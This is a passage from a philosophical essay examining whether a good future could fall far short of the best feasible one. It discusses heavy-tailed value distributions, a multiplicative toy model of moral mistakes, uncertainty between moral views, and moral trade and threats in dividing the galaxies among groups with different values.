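The claim is true if the average value of D* is less than a thousandth of the average value of D°. For example, the claim is true if the best uses produce 10,000 units of value and the others average 5. It is false if the others average 50, even though the best uses are still 200 times as valuable.

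An ordinary good future would fall short even if the gap between the best use and an ordinary one were much smaller than a thousandfold. If the best use were only three times as good, a universe full of ordinary uses would be about a third as good as one full of the best use. The thousandfold gap matters instead for whether nearly all futures are either superb or almost worthless by comparison.

To estimate how far a very good future would fall short of the best one, we need to know what people are likely to do, and they won't choose at random. *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore rejects the argument that the gap is huge because almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Almost every possible arrangement of matter also fails to be a working car, but carmakers still produce working cars. Stein-Perlman also argues partly from the fact that great uses of power are a tiny subset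 of the possible ones. His claim that the people who want great outcomes have a tiny share of influence is more relevant to what people are likely to do.

How far the best uses of resources exceed the median depends on how heavy the distribution's tail is, meaning how common extreme values are. Suppose the efficiency of good uses follows a lognormal distribution, so that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If one standard deviation multiplies efficiency by 2.7, the use at the 99.9th percentile is about 22 times as good as the median. If one standard deviation multiplies it by 7.4, that use is about 480 times as good. The real distribution must also include negative values, since people can use resources to cause suffering, and have an upper limit, since physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy can support.

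### What human experience suggests

If conscious experience is all that matters, we can look to our own lives for clues about how much better the best experiences are than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that love brought him such ecstasy that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it. Fyodor Dostoevsky said of the happiness he felt during his epilepsy that a few seconds were worth ten years of life. If "a few seconds" means ten, his claim implies that each second of bliss was over 30 million times as good as an ordinary one. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both men were exaggerating.

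Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to measure such differences. They propose that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 they ran a pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They discarded 13 of the 110 responses because these seemed to come from bots or people who weren't answering seriously, leaving 97 adults aged 21 to 64. Respondents recalled their most intense pleasures and pains, rated them on a slider from 0 to 10, and said how many times more intense the top experience was than the second.

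Over half said it was at least twice as intense. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain, but the averages were about 5 because a few people gave much higher numbers. The main analysis left out six answers of 100 or more.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reason that if intensity also halved at each further step down, an experience about six or seven steps below the most intense would be only a hundredth as intense. However, their survey measured only the first step. The gap was also much smaller in the slider ratings, where the median was 9.6 for the greatest pleasure and 8.5 for the second greatest. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people squeeze a wide range of experience into the top of the scale. Some respondents may have struggled with the numbers, because about one in six of the otherwise usable answers rated the second most intense experience above the first.

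They also simulated people who each recalled 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. The survey answers fitted a lognormal distribution of experiences better than a normal one, which is some evidence of a heavy tail in what people remember. But even if the greatest human pleasure is 100 times as intense as the mildest, it may be far less than 1,000 times as good as an ordinary happy life.

Other evidence suggests a narrower range. According to Weber-Fechner laws, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each tenfold increase in the stimulus adds the same amount. Light, sound and weight roughly follow this pattern, and there are signs that pleasant feelings do too. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that both kinds of evidence could be right. More ice cream may soon add very little pleasure, while holding your newborn child is vastly better than any amount of ice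 cream.

People's choices also count against a large gap. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports straw polls in which people generally refused a 50-50 gamble between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. They may just have been afraid of dying, so the essay offers two further choices. In both, one option is ten years as good as the best experiences of your life. In the first choice, the alternative is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad overall. In the second, the alternative is three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years.

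If you care only about the expected total of good experience, you should take the first alternative if the best possible experience is more than 1,000 times as good as the best you have had. You should take the second if it is more than about 1,200 times as good, since ten years contain about 1,200 periods of three days. The essay finds the guaranteed ten years better, or at least not clearly worse. The second choice is the more useful test because it involves no risk, but you might still choose badly if you can't imagine the best possible experience.

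Future minds may also be capable of much greater happiness than ours. Natural selection favored making pain more extreme than pleasure, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a minute but can't gain nearly as much in that time. A mind designed for happiness might have joys as intense as our worst pains. This is a reason not to treat human pleasure as the limit, but it doesn't show how high the limit is.

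Other theories of wellbeing are even harder to apply. If wellbeing means getting what you want, we have to decide whether a being with much stronger desires gains more from satisfying them. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is 1,000 times better than enjoying a sunset. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that we should be agnostic about the thousandfold claim.

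In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill are more confident that value per unit of resources follows a fat-tailed distribution. They think this is likely partly because wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes all follow one. The comparison with health programmes is the most relevant, since a city's size doesn't measure how much good it does. Their argument also requires a smaller gap between the best use of matter and other likely uses, because a mostly-great future is already a narrow target if few likely uses are even half as good as the best.

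They add that if you are merely unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed, the average of the possibilities will be fat-tailed. That depends on whether we hold fixed the value of an ordinary use or the value of the best use. Suppose the best use is equally likely to be ten times or 1,000 times as good as an ordinary one. If an ordinary use is worth 1 in both cases, the best is worth 505 on average, and an ordinary use has about 0.2% of that value. But if the best use is worth 1 in both cases, an ordinary use is worth about 5% of it on average. *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that holding the value of an ordinary use fixed can let the most extreme possibilities dominate the average. If we also consider that the best use might be 100,000 times as good, ten billion times as good and so on, and our confidence in these possibilities falls more slowly than the multiples grow, the expected value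 of the best use is infinite.

### When one mistake spoils the rest

Even if no single use of matter is extraordinarily good, a civilisation could lose most of its potential value by getting one important thing wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with serious moral flaws, such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and that even the victims often didn't see these as wrong. Many moral views still imply that the present world contains a catastrophe, though they differ on what it is. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases, and people concerned about animals to the tens of billions living in misery on farms.

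Future mistakes could be just as hard to notice. Society might treat digital minds as property, which could be wrong even if they enjoyed their work. It might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, the way most countries ban recreational drugs. Or it might fill the galaxies with copies of one very happy life when variety is an important part of what makes a world good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how such mistakes combine. With five factors, the value of the future is:

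V = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅

Each factor is independent of the others and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If four factors are perfect and the fifth is 0.1, the future is worth only 0.1, although the average of its factors is 0.82. The mean value of V is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The chance that a future is worth at least v is:

P(V ≥ v) = 1 − v × (1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24), where t = −ln v

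In this model, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the future at the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible one. It is worth about 0.48, and about 1.6% of futures are worth at least half that. The future at their usual benchmark, the 99.99th percentile, is worth about 0.64 here, and only about 0.6% of futures are worth at least half that. A future that scores 0.8 on every factor is worth 0.33, so it barely qualifies as mostly great by the usual benchmark.

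These low figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The next table varies the number of factors or how they combine, while keeping each factor between 0 and 1 and using the 99.99th percentile.

| How the factors work | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|
| Two independent factors, multiplied | 16% |
| Five independent factors, multiplied | 0.6% |
| Ten independent factors, multiplied | 0.08% |
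| Five factors that always have the same value, multiplied | 13% |
| Five independent factors, averaged | 62% |

The factors are probably not independent, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably handle other moral questions better too. The factors might also all be high. If material abundance and freedom kept every factor above 0.9, even the worst future would be worth more than 0.59. Whether we should multiply the factors depends on which goods they represent. On the total view, the value of a population is the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing, but a world with little beauty might still be very good if its people were happy and free.

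The model also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction. If one factor could range from −1 to 1, half of all futures would have negative value and the mean would be zero. If two factors could, a future with two terrible wrongs would count as good because the two negatives would multiply to a positive, which is absurd. The model shows how a civilisation can do well on most things and still lose most of the value, but its percentages aren't estimates of our chances.

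Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people underestimate this danger because we quickly get used to improvements. We think life would be nearly perfect if we had one more thing, and when we get it we want something else. MacAskill gives the example of Cockaigne, the medieval myth of a land with endless food and youth. Medieval peasants would probably think people in rich countries today live there, but we can see how far from perfect our societies are. Future people might not notice what they are missing, especially if they could alter their desires until they were satisfied.

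### Whether people would settle for "pretty good"

Stein-Perlman thinks the default result of aligned superintelligence is plausibly a "pretty good" failure, in which many or most influential people get what they want but wiser versions of them would object. MaxRa, the commenter who thought Earthly Utopia was an unlikely end point, doubted that such an outcome would last. MaxRa argued that as people grew wealthier, they would learn how much more value they could create, and that an aligned AI would help them create it.

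MaxRa also raised the economist Robin Hanson's speculation that a world government might ban space settlement, or try to control it tightly, because independent colonies could escape its rules on competition and population growth. MaxRa doubted that the desire for control would be strong enough to stop people from exploring and expanding.

Stein-Perlman replied with a scenario in which a state controls an aligned superintelligence, but its leaders have never heard of ideas such as a long reflection, don't see why they matter, or can't get them past political opponents. The leaders use the system for familiar purposes. Eventually they might permanently direct it towards some ordinary goal, forbid anyone to optimise the universe for anything, or drift into a stable state where nobody ever decides what to optimise the universe for. He expected public debate to focus on privacy and jobs, and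 people to picture the distant future as humans flying around in spaceships.

Neither of them had much evidence, and Stein-Perlman admitted that he should have written more about specific failures. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a more developed version of MaxRa's optimism. Suppose a person's satisfaction is:

U = f(x) + g(y)

If the value people get from spending on themselves levels off, while the value they get from spending on doing good keeps rising at a steady rate, a rich enough person will spend almost all of any extra wealth on doing good, even if they care about it only slightly. With whole galaxies to spend, nearly everyone might become a philanthropist.

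The argument assumes that selfish desires level off, but some people might want to live as long as possible or collect as many star systems as they can. Several people might each want to be the richest, and no amount of wealth could satisfy them all. People who want to do good may also be wrong about what is good, and might, for example, fill their galaxies with temples to their god. The argument therefore gives us much more reason to expect people to use the galaxies than to expect them to use the galaxies well.

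### Whether futures are either great or not

The answer affects whether it makes sense to divide futures into great ones and the rest. The strongest justification for that division is Dichotomy, the thesis that whatever we do, the difference humanity makes will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some very high value. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines Dichotomy because Bostrom thinks the idea of existential risk is most useful when futures fall into these two groups. If they do, there is little to gain from improving a future within its group.

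Bostrom suggests that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best path, much as an object that fails to escape a planet's gravity falls all the way in. On this view, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing any argument that might change his mind. The world could end up anywhere between very bad and very good, depending on what he wanted.

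Extremity of the Best offers another route to Dichotomy. If the best use is over 1,000 times as good as ordinary ones, a civilisation that doesn't aim for it will score close to zero. But different groups may control different parts of space. Suppose the best use is exactly 1,000 times as good as an ordinary one, and groups that choose it control 30% of the matter. If the others make ordinary use of the rest and nobody bargains, the score is:

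0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.3007

The score could be almost anything between 0 and 1, depending on how the groups divide the matter. Moving one more percentage point of the matter to the best use would add about 0.01, which is 14 times what all the ordinary uses contribute together. That would be an enormous improvement, even though it would neither prevent an existential catastrophe nor make the future great.

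This argument is less convincing if one controller decides how to use everything. A controller with a single aim might choose the best use everywhere or nowhere. But even an absolute ruler could divide the galaxies between personal projects and doing good, and a state would probably have many citizens to please. Dividing futures into great and not great reminds us how much we could lose, but it is a poor guide to choices that affect how much of the matter people use well.

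### Comparing the two shortfalls

If value is a matter of degree, we can ask whether we stand to lose more by failing to survive or by surviving and doing badly. In MacAskill's example of an 80% chance of survival and 10% of the best feasible value after that, the second shortfall is 36 times the first. If S is the chance of survival and F is the value achieved given survival, the general formula is:

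ratio = S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F

MacAskill's figures are an 80% chance of survival (S) and, if we survive, a future worth 10% of the best feasible one (F). With these figures, raising F to 100% would add 36 times (4 × 9) as much expected value as raising S to 100%. If S were 99% and F were 1%, the ratio would be almost 10,000. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill adds that raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival, since both would raise the expected value from 8% to 10%.

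The ratio is above 1 whenever S is greater than F. If F is 10%, even someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of survival should think the second shortfall is nine times as large as the first. At a 5% chance, the first would be about twice as large as the second. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. One commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* argued that people who study AI alignment closely tend to become more pessimistic, while another replied that pessimists are more likely to enter the field.

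MacAskill also thinks people are more likely to neglect the second shortfall, because their wish to survive is so much stronger. He says Americans together would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. Neglect of the second shortfall may leave more good opportunities to reduce it, but also makes support for them harder to win.

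The formula treats S and F as separate, although they may affect each other. A commenter suggested that a single world power might make survival more likely but flourishing less so, since competition has driven much of human progress. MacAskill agreed about the history but thought it unclear whether the future would follow the same pattern. He also pointed out that the worlds in which our efforts prevent a catastrophe are likely to be dangerous ones, where other things, such as relations between the great powers, may be going badly too. If those worlds would achieve only 5% of the best feasible value instead of 10%, removing the whole 20% risk would add one percentage point instead of two. If they would be worse than extinction, saving them would lower the expected value of the future.

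## Which conclusions survive without the assumptions

Stein-Perlman remarks that some of his conclusions hold without his normative and empirical assumptions, but he doesn't say which. We can find out by dropping one assumption at a time and keeping the rest. The test is therefore not his, and he might judge some cases differently. It covers five conclusions:

- Earth and the next few centuries add almost nothing to the value of the future.
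- A great future has to use nearly all reachable matter well.
- A future that seems wonderful can lose most of the attainable value.
- An aligned superintelligence with a well-meaning controller is not enough for a great future.
- Irreversible choices should wait for reflection.

The results depend on what replaces each assumption. Instead of linear value, the test uses an easygoing bounded view, on which one flourishing star system is enough to get halfway to the upper limit on value. This view counts only humanity's own contribution and subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit. For time discounting, the test uses rates of 0.01% and 1.5% a year. To drop lasting control, it assumes that later people undo whatever a controller decides but civilisation survives.

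| What we assume instead | Earth and the near term add almost nothing | Nearly all reachable matter must be well used | A wonderful-seeming future can lose most value | A well-meaning controller isn't enough | Irreversible choices should wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value has a low limit | Fails for Earth, holds for the near term | Fails | Weaker | Weaker | Holds |
| Creating people adds no value | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds for galaxies, not for medicine |
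| Later wellbeing counts for less | Holds at 0.01%, fails at 1.5% | Fails | Holds | Holds | Short waits only |
| Only biological lives count | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Nobody can leave the solar system | Holds | Holds within the solar system | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| No control lasts | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Mostly fails |

The claims about wonderful-seeming futures and well-meaning controllers hold up best, since changing any single assumption refutes neither. The claim about using nearly all reachable matter is the most fragile. The advice to wait has problems in three of the six rows, even though it sounds like common sense.

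### The less obvious results

A low limit on value makes Earth important without making the next few centuries important. If ten billion years of Earthly Utopia would be worth half the possible value, the first thousand of those years would contribute less than a ten-millionth of it.

On the same view, a small civilisation can be excellent but can still lose most of its value through a wrong that nobody notices. If hidden misery cancelled 70% of the good in a single star system, its score would fall from 0.5 to about 0.19. The people there could make up for this by settling more stars, so the table entry is "weaker" rather than "holds".

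On this view, a well-meaning controller has an easier goal but could still fail to reach it. Stein-Perlman lists several failures that don't depend on the size of the universe. The members of a governing body might never reach the agreement their rules require, a discontented faction might seize the system, or officials might bind the system to a badly written constitution to prevent something worse.

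The controller could ask the superintelligence for advice, but might not take it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill's sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, points out that politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice. Someone who wants to help the poor, and believes this is the best thing to do, can also keep wanting to help them after learning that something else would be better. Similarly, if you were buying your partner a birthday present and suspected that after countless years of ethical reflection you would spend the money on strangers, you would probably still buy the present.

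Even if creating people adds no value, a controller who looks after everyone now alive can fall far short of the best outcome. Suppose the controller gives them 40 more happy years but rejects life extension as unnatural. On Bostrom's figures, they get less than 3% of the 1,400 years they could have had. If creating people adds no value, the value at stake is usually on Earth and in the near future, although distant galaxies still matter if people will settle them whatever we do.

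The same view complicates the case for waiting. A thousand years of debate about the galaxies does little harm to existing people if they already have the medicine they need to live that long. If the medicine is delayed too, they all die before the debate ends. Death is also irreversible, so anyone who argues for postponing irreversible choices has to explain why withholding a treatment doesn't count as one.

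Discounting increases the loss from delay. Without a discount, a thousand years of reflection loses at most about a millionth of the attainable value. With a discount rate of 0.01% a year, the same delay loses about 10%, and at 1.5% a year, a delay of only 46 years halves the value of whatever has to wait.

If no one can keep control permanently, there is much less reason to wait before deciding, because later people will replace a bad first decision. Extinction would still be permanent, so choices that risk it should still wait. But without lasting control, a society also couldn't keep the galaxies unclaimed while it decides.

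All of the results hold even if digital minds can't feel, since biological people could live around other stars too. The case against relying on good intentions even gets stronger, because a kind controller could fill the galaxies with machines meant to be blissful and achieve nothing. Earth would also still be unimportant if people could never leave the solar system, since nearly all of the Sun's light misses it.

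Dropping one assumption at a time can make the conclusions look more robust than they are. If only biological lives count and nobody can leave the solar system, artificial habitats could still hold far more people than Earth. If such habitats are also impossible, nearly all the value is on Earth.

### Being unsure which view is right

A controller may be unsure which of these assumptions to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three kinds of utilitarianism. One puts no limit on how good or bad a future can be, one limits both, and one limits only how good it can be.

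| | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

With equal confidence in each view, the average score of common-sense utopia is:

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.53

This average is arbitrary because the numbers in each column only measure how futures compare under one view, not how much a point in one column is worth in another.

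Which option is better can depend on the exchange rate. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. We can calculate each option's average score from the scores above, counting a near-best future as 1 and the dystopia as the worst feasible future. These averages can be meaningfully compared only within each row.

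| What counts equally on all three views | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst future and the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| The spread of values, if the four futures are equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Whatever each pair of views seems to agree on | 167 | 1,667 |

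The ambitious option comes out far worse than extinction under the first method and ten times as good as the safe option under the fourth. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three methods because the exchange rate would change whenever astronomers revised the size of the reachable universe. They find the fourth more plausible, but its result depends on how likely various futures are. Under their own assumptions about those probabilities, the safe option comes out slightly ahead.

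The last method compares the views in pairs. The view with no limits and the view that limits only the good both count suffering in proportion to its amount, so a given hell is presumably equally bad on both. Matching their scores for the worst future means multiplying every score in the first column by 10,000. The two views with limits give the same score to every future better than extinction, so their scores stay as they are. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the view with no limits and 1 on each of the other two, while common-sense utopia is worth 1, 0.8 and 0.8. On average, common-sense utopia has about 0.026% of the value of the best feasible future, down from 53% before the rescaling.

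*Beyond Existential Risk* mentions another possible exchange rate, under which someone stubbing a toe today is equally bad on every view. This too would make the best futures worth more on a view with no limits than on one with limits.

On the pair-by-pair scale, the ambitious option wins if the controller has more than about 15% confidence in the view with no limits, even if all the remaining confidence goes to the view that limits only the good. Some people reject linear views because they let tiny chances of enormous value decide the outcome in every case. This scale has a similar problem, since a modest suspicion that value has no limit decides the outcome in nearly every case.

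In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a way to resist this. If people with these different views had divided influence before anyone knew what the universe was like, those who put no limit on value would have wanted most of their influence in universes where they could create far more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. In exchange, they would have given up influence in a universe like ours. If we should respect that imaginary bargain, their view should get little influence here.

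### Reserving Earth, or the whole galaxy

A controller who can divide the matter may not need an exchange rate between moral views. Forethought describes an arrangement in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, while total utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy. The utilitarians give up one galaxy in about 20 billion. The first group's view puts a low upper limit on value, and the Milky Way has more stars than they need to come close to it. If both groups judge the result to be almost as good as possible, it makes no difference how we compare their scales of value.

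Setting aside Earth alone would give up even less, because the sunlight that falls on it is a negligible share of the reachable starlight. People who care mainly about those alive today, or who discount the future at 1.5% a year, want good lives on Earth over the next few centuries. They could have that while others prepared to settle distant galaxies. When rejecting an assumption makes Earth important to people, others can therefore reach agreement with them by giving up very little of the reachable matter.

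The Earthly Utopia bargain is wasteful because nearly all of its appeal comes from life on Earth, which would be just as good without the ban on using resources elsewhere. Someone who valued a small human world for its own sake could ask for a protected solar system and let others use everything beyond it.

People could also reach such an arrangement by bargaining. In *Moral Trade*, Ord defines a moral trade as an exchange after which both sides think the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling and in return Annie stops littering.

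Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups with different values can expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. Suppose two groups compete for all the reachable matter, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the loser gets nothing. On a scale where 1 is the best outcome by a group's own values, each group's expected score is 0.5. If one group would be satisfied with the Milky Way, they can agree that it gets the Milky Way and the other group gets the rest, which gives both a score of almost 1.

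Other differences also make trade possible. Some groups might want rocky planets at a comfortable distance from their stars, while others want only energy. Groups might also differ in how soon they want resources and how willing they are to accept a claim on a galaxy that aliens may already have settled. Forethought expects superintelligent negotiators to find many such deals easily and to make contracts that nobody can break. Unbreakable contracts depend on the assumption of lasting control, since a promise to leave the Milky Way alone offers little protection if the owners of 20 billion galaxies can later change their minds.

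Arguments about convergence and trade have changed at least one estimate of how well the future will go. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if we survive, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to about 10%, and after more analysis settled on 5–10%.

### What people would do with a trillion stars

The earlier argument that rich people will spend nearly all their extra wealth on doing good relies on what economists call quasilinear preferences. A simple version shows how rich they would have to be:

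U = ln(x) + a × y, where x + y = W

Here W is the number of star systems a person owns, x is how many they keep for themselves, and y is how many they devote to doing good. The constant a measures how much they care about doing good. Keeping an extra star system adds about 1/x to their utility, so they keep more until 1/x falls to a. At that point they have kept 1/a star systems, and they devote the rest to doing good.

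Suppose a is one millionth, so the person cares very little about doing good. They would keep up to a million star systems and give away any beyond that, so they would give nothing if they owned only half a million. If the reachable stars were divided equally among everyone now alive, each person would get more than a trillion, and this rather selfish person would give away over 99.9999% of their share.

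Forethought checks the idea against what rich people do today. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Their giving is weak evidence against the argument, because under the formula people below the threshold would give nothing. But nobody has reached the threshold yet, so evidence for it is hard to find.

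The formula also assumes that selfish wants level off, but some may not. A person might want 2,000 identical blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has.

Altruists' share of the world's wealth might keep growing over time, because people who care about future generations have a reason to save more. This will have little effect if people settle the major questions early.

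Early bargaining has advantages. Someone living on an ordinary income might trade a claim to a trillion distant stars for a long and comfortable life. Once that person is rich, further comforts are worth little to them, and they may want a star for every star they give up. People also don't yet know what they would value after long reflection, which could make them more willing to accept fair rules.

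This conflicts with the advice to wait. If a society finishes reflecting before it bargains, its members may by then be certain, rich and hard to satisfy. A possible compromise is to agree early on a few protections, such as a reserved Earth and a share of the galaxies for each group, and leave open how each share is used. But poor people could still sell their shares for far less than they would later think them worth, so the rules might have to limit early sales.

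### Where trade stops helping

Trade does much less for two groups with linear values. If each wants as much matter as possible but they disagree about how best to use it, an equal split gives each a score of 0.5. Having values that seem similar doesn't help. Forethought imagines two people who both value worship but serve different gods, and suggests that either would gain more by trading with an environmentalist. Two classical utilitarians could have the same problem if they disagreed about which experiences are best or what size of brain produces them most efficiently.

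Two groups with different values would do better than splitting matter equally if they could find a use of it that both value highly. For example, people who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom might create beings who are both blissful and wise. If this achieved 80% of what each group wanted from every unit of matter, each would score 0.8 instead of 0.5. Forethought thinks such overlaps are unlikely when each view's best use of matter is very specific.

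Without an overlap, the result depends on how much matter people with the right values control before they trade. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences of any kind as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists would then make up about 1% of people with linear preferences. Even if all of these altruists had found the correct view, they might control only about 1% of the matter that people with linear preferences divide among themselves.

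Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes how people with rival linear preferences could gain far more by putting their resources into a good they all value. Suppose a million people have equal shares of resources, and each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good. If each uses their share for simulations of themselves, each gets a millionth of what they could get by owning everything. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as they could produce alone, so each is a thousand times better off. By their own standards, they still reach only a thousandth of the maximum, but the future could be near-best if the shared good is also what is really valuable. Each person would be tempted to use their own share for simulations while the others provide the shared good, so the agreement would need reliable enforcement.

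Threats could make bargaining harmful. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without her. Stein-Perlman adds that negotiators who commit to carrying out threats might cause a catastrophe by misjudging how the other side will respond.

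Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much damage a few threats could do. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst threats they can and use the rest perfectly. If goods and bads count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bads count 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction. Preventing threats by law may be difficult because it is hard to define exactly which ones should be illegal. Courts can punish someone who threatens violence, but telling a friend that you will be miserable unless they lend you money is not a crime.

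Forethought's judgements about whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future vary with how value works:

| How value works | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Low limit on good, bads subtracted first, bads not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Low limit on good, bads subtracted first, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Low limit on good, goods and bads valued separately | Unlikely | Likely |
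| No limit | Unlikely, unless rival groups can share | Unlikely, unless rival groups can share |
| No limit, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The third row looks too hopeful about a world without threats. If we value goods and bads separately, one star system's worth of misery can stop the future from being mostly great, and people could create that much through ordinary cruelty or neglect.

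Trade also requires several parties with something to offer. If one person or a small group holds all the power, the correct moral view may have no supporters among them. If many people share power but decide by majority vote, the majority can ban things it merely dislikes but a minority values highly. A controller who was unsure about morality could still choose to divide the galaxies, but only if they took other views seriously.

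Finally, some people object to what others do, wherever they do it. Someone who thinks it wrong to own digital minds will object to it in every galaxy. Reserving the Milky Way for people with this view won't satisfy them if others fill billions of galaxies with digital servants. Some environmentalists would consider any large settlement of space a catastrophe, however fairly people divided it.

People whose main concern is suffering may be easier to satisfy, because settlers could agree to create none. Even if that agreement made the settlers' galaxies 5% less valuable to total utilitarians, they should accept it if refusing meant more than a 5% chance of losing everything in a conflict.
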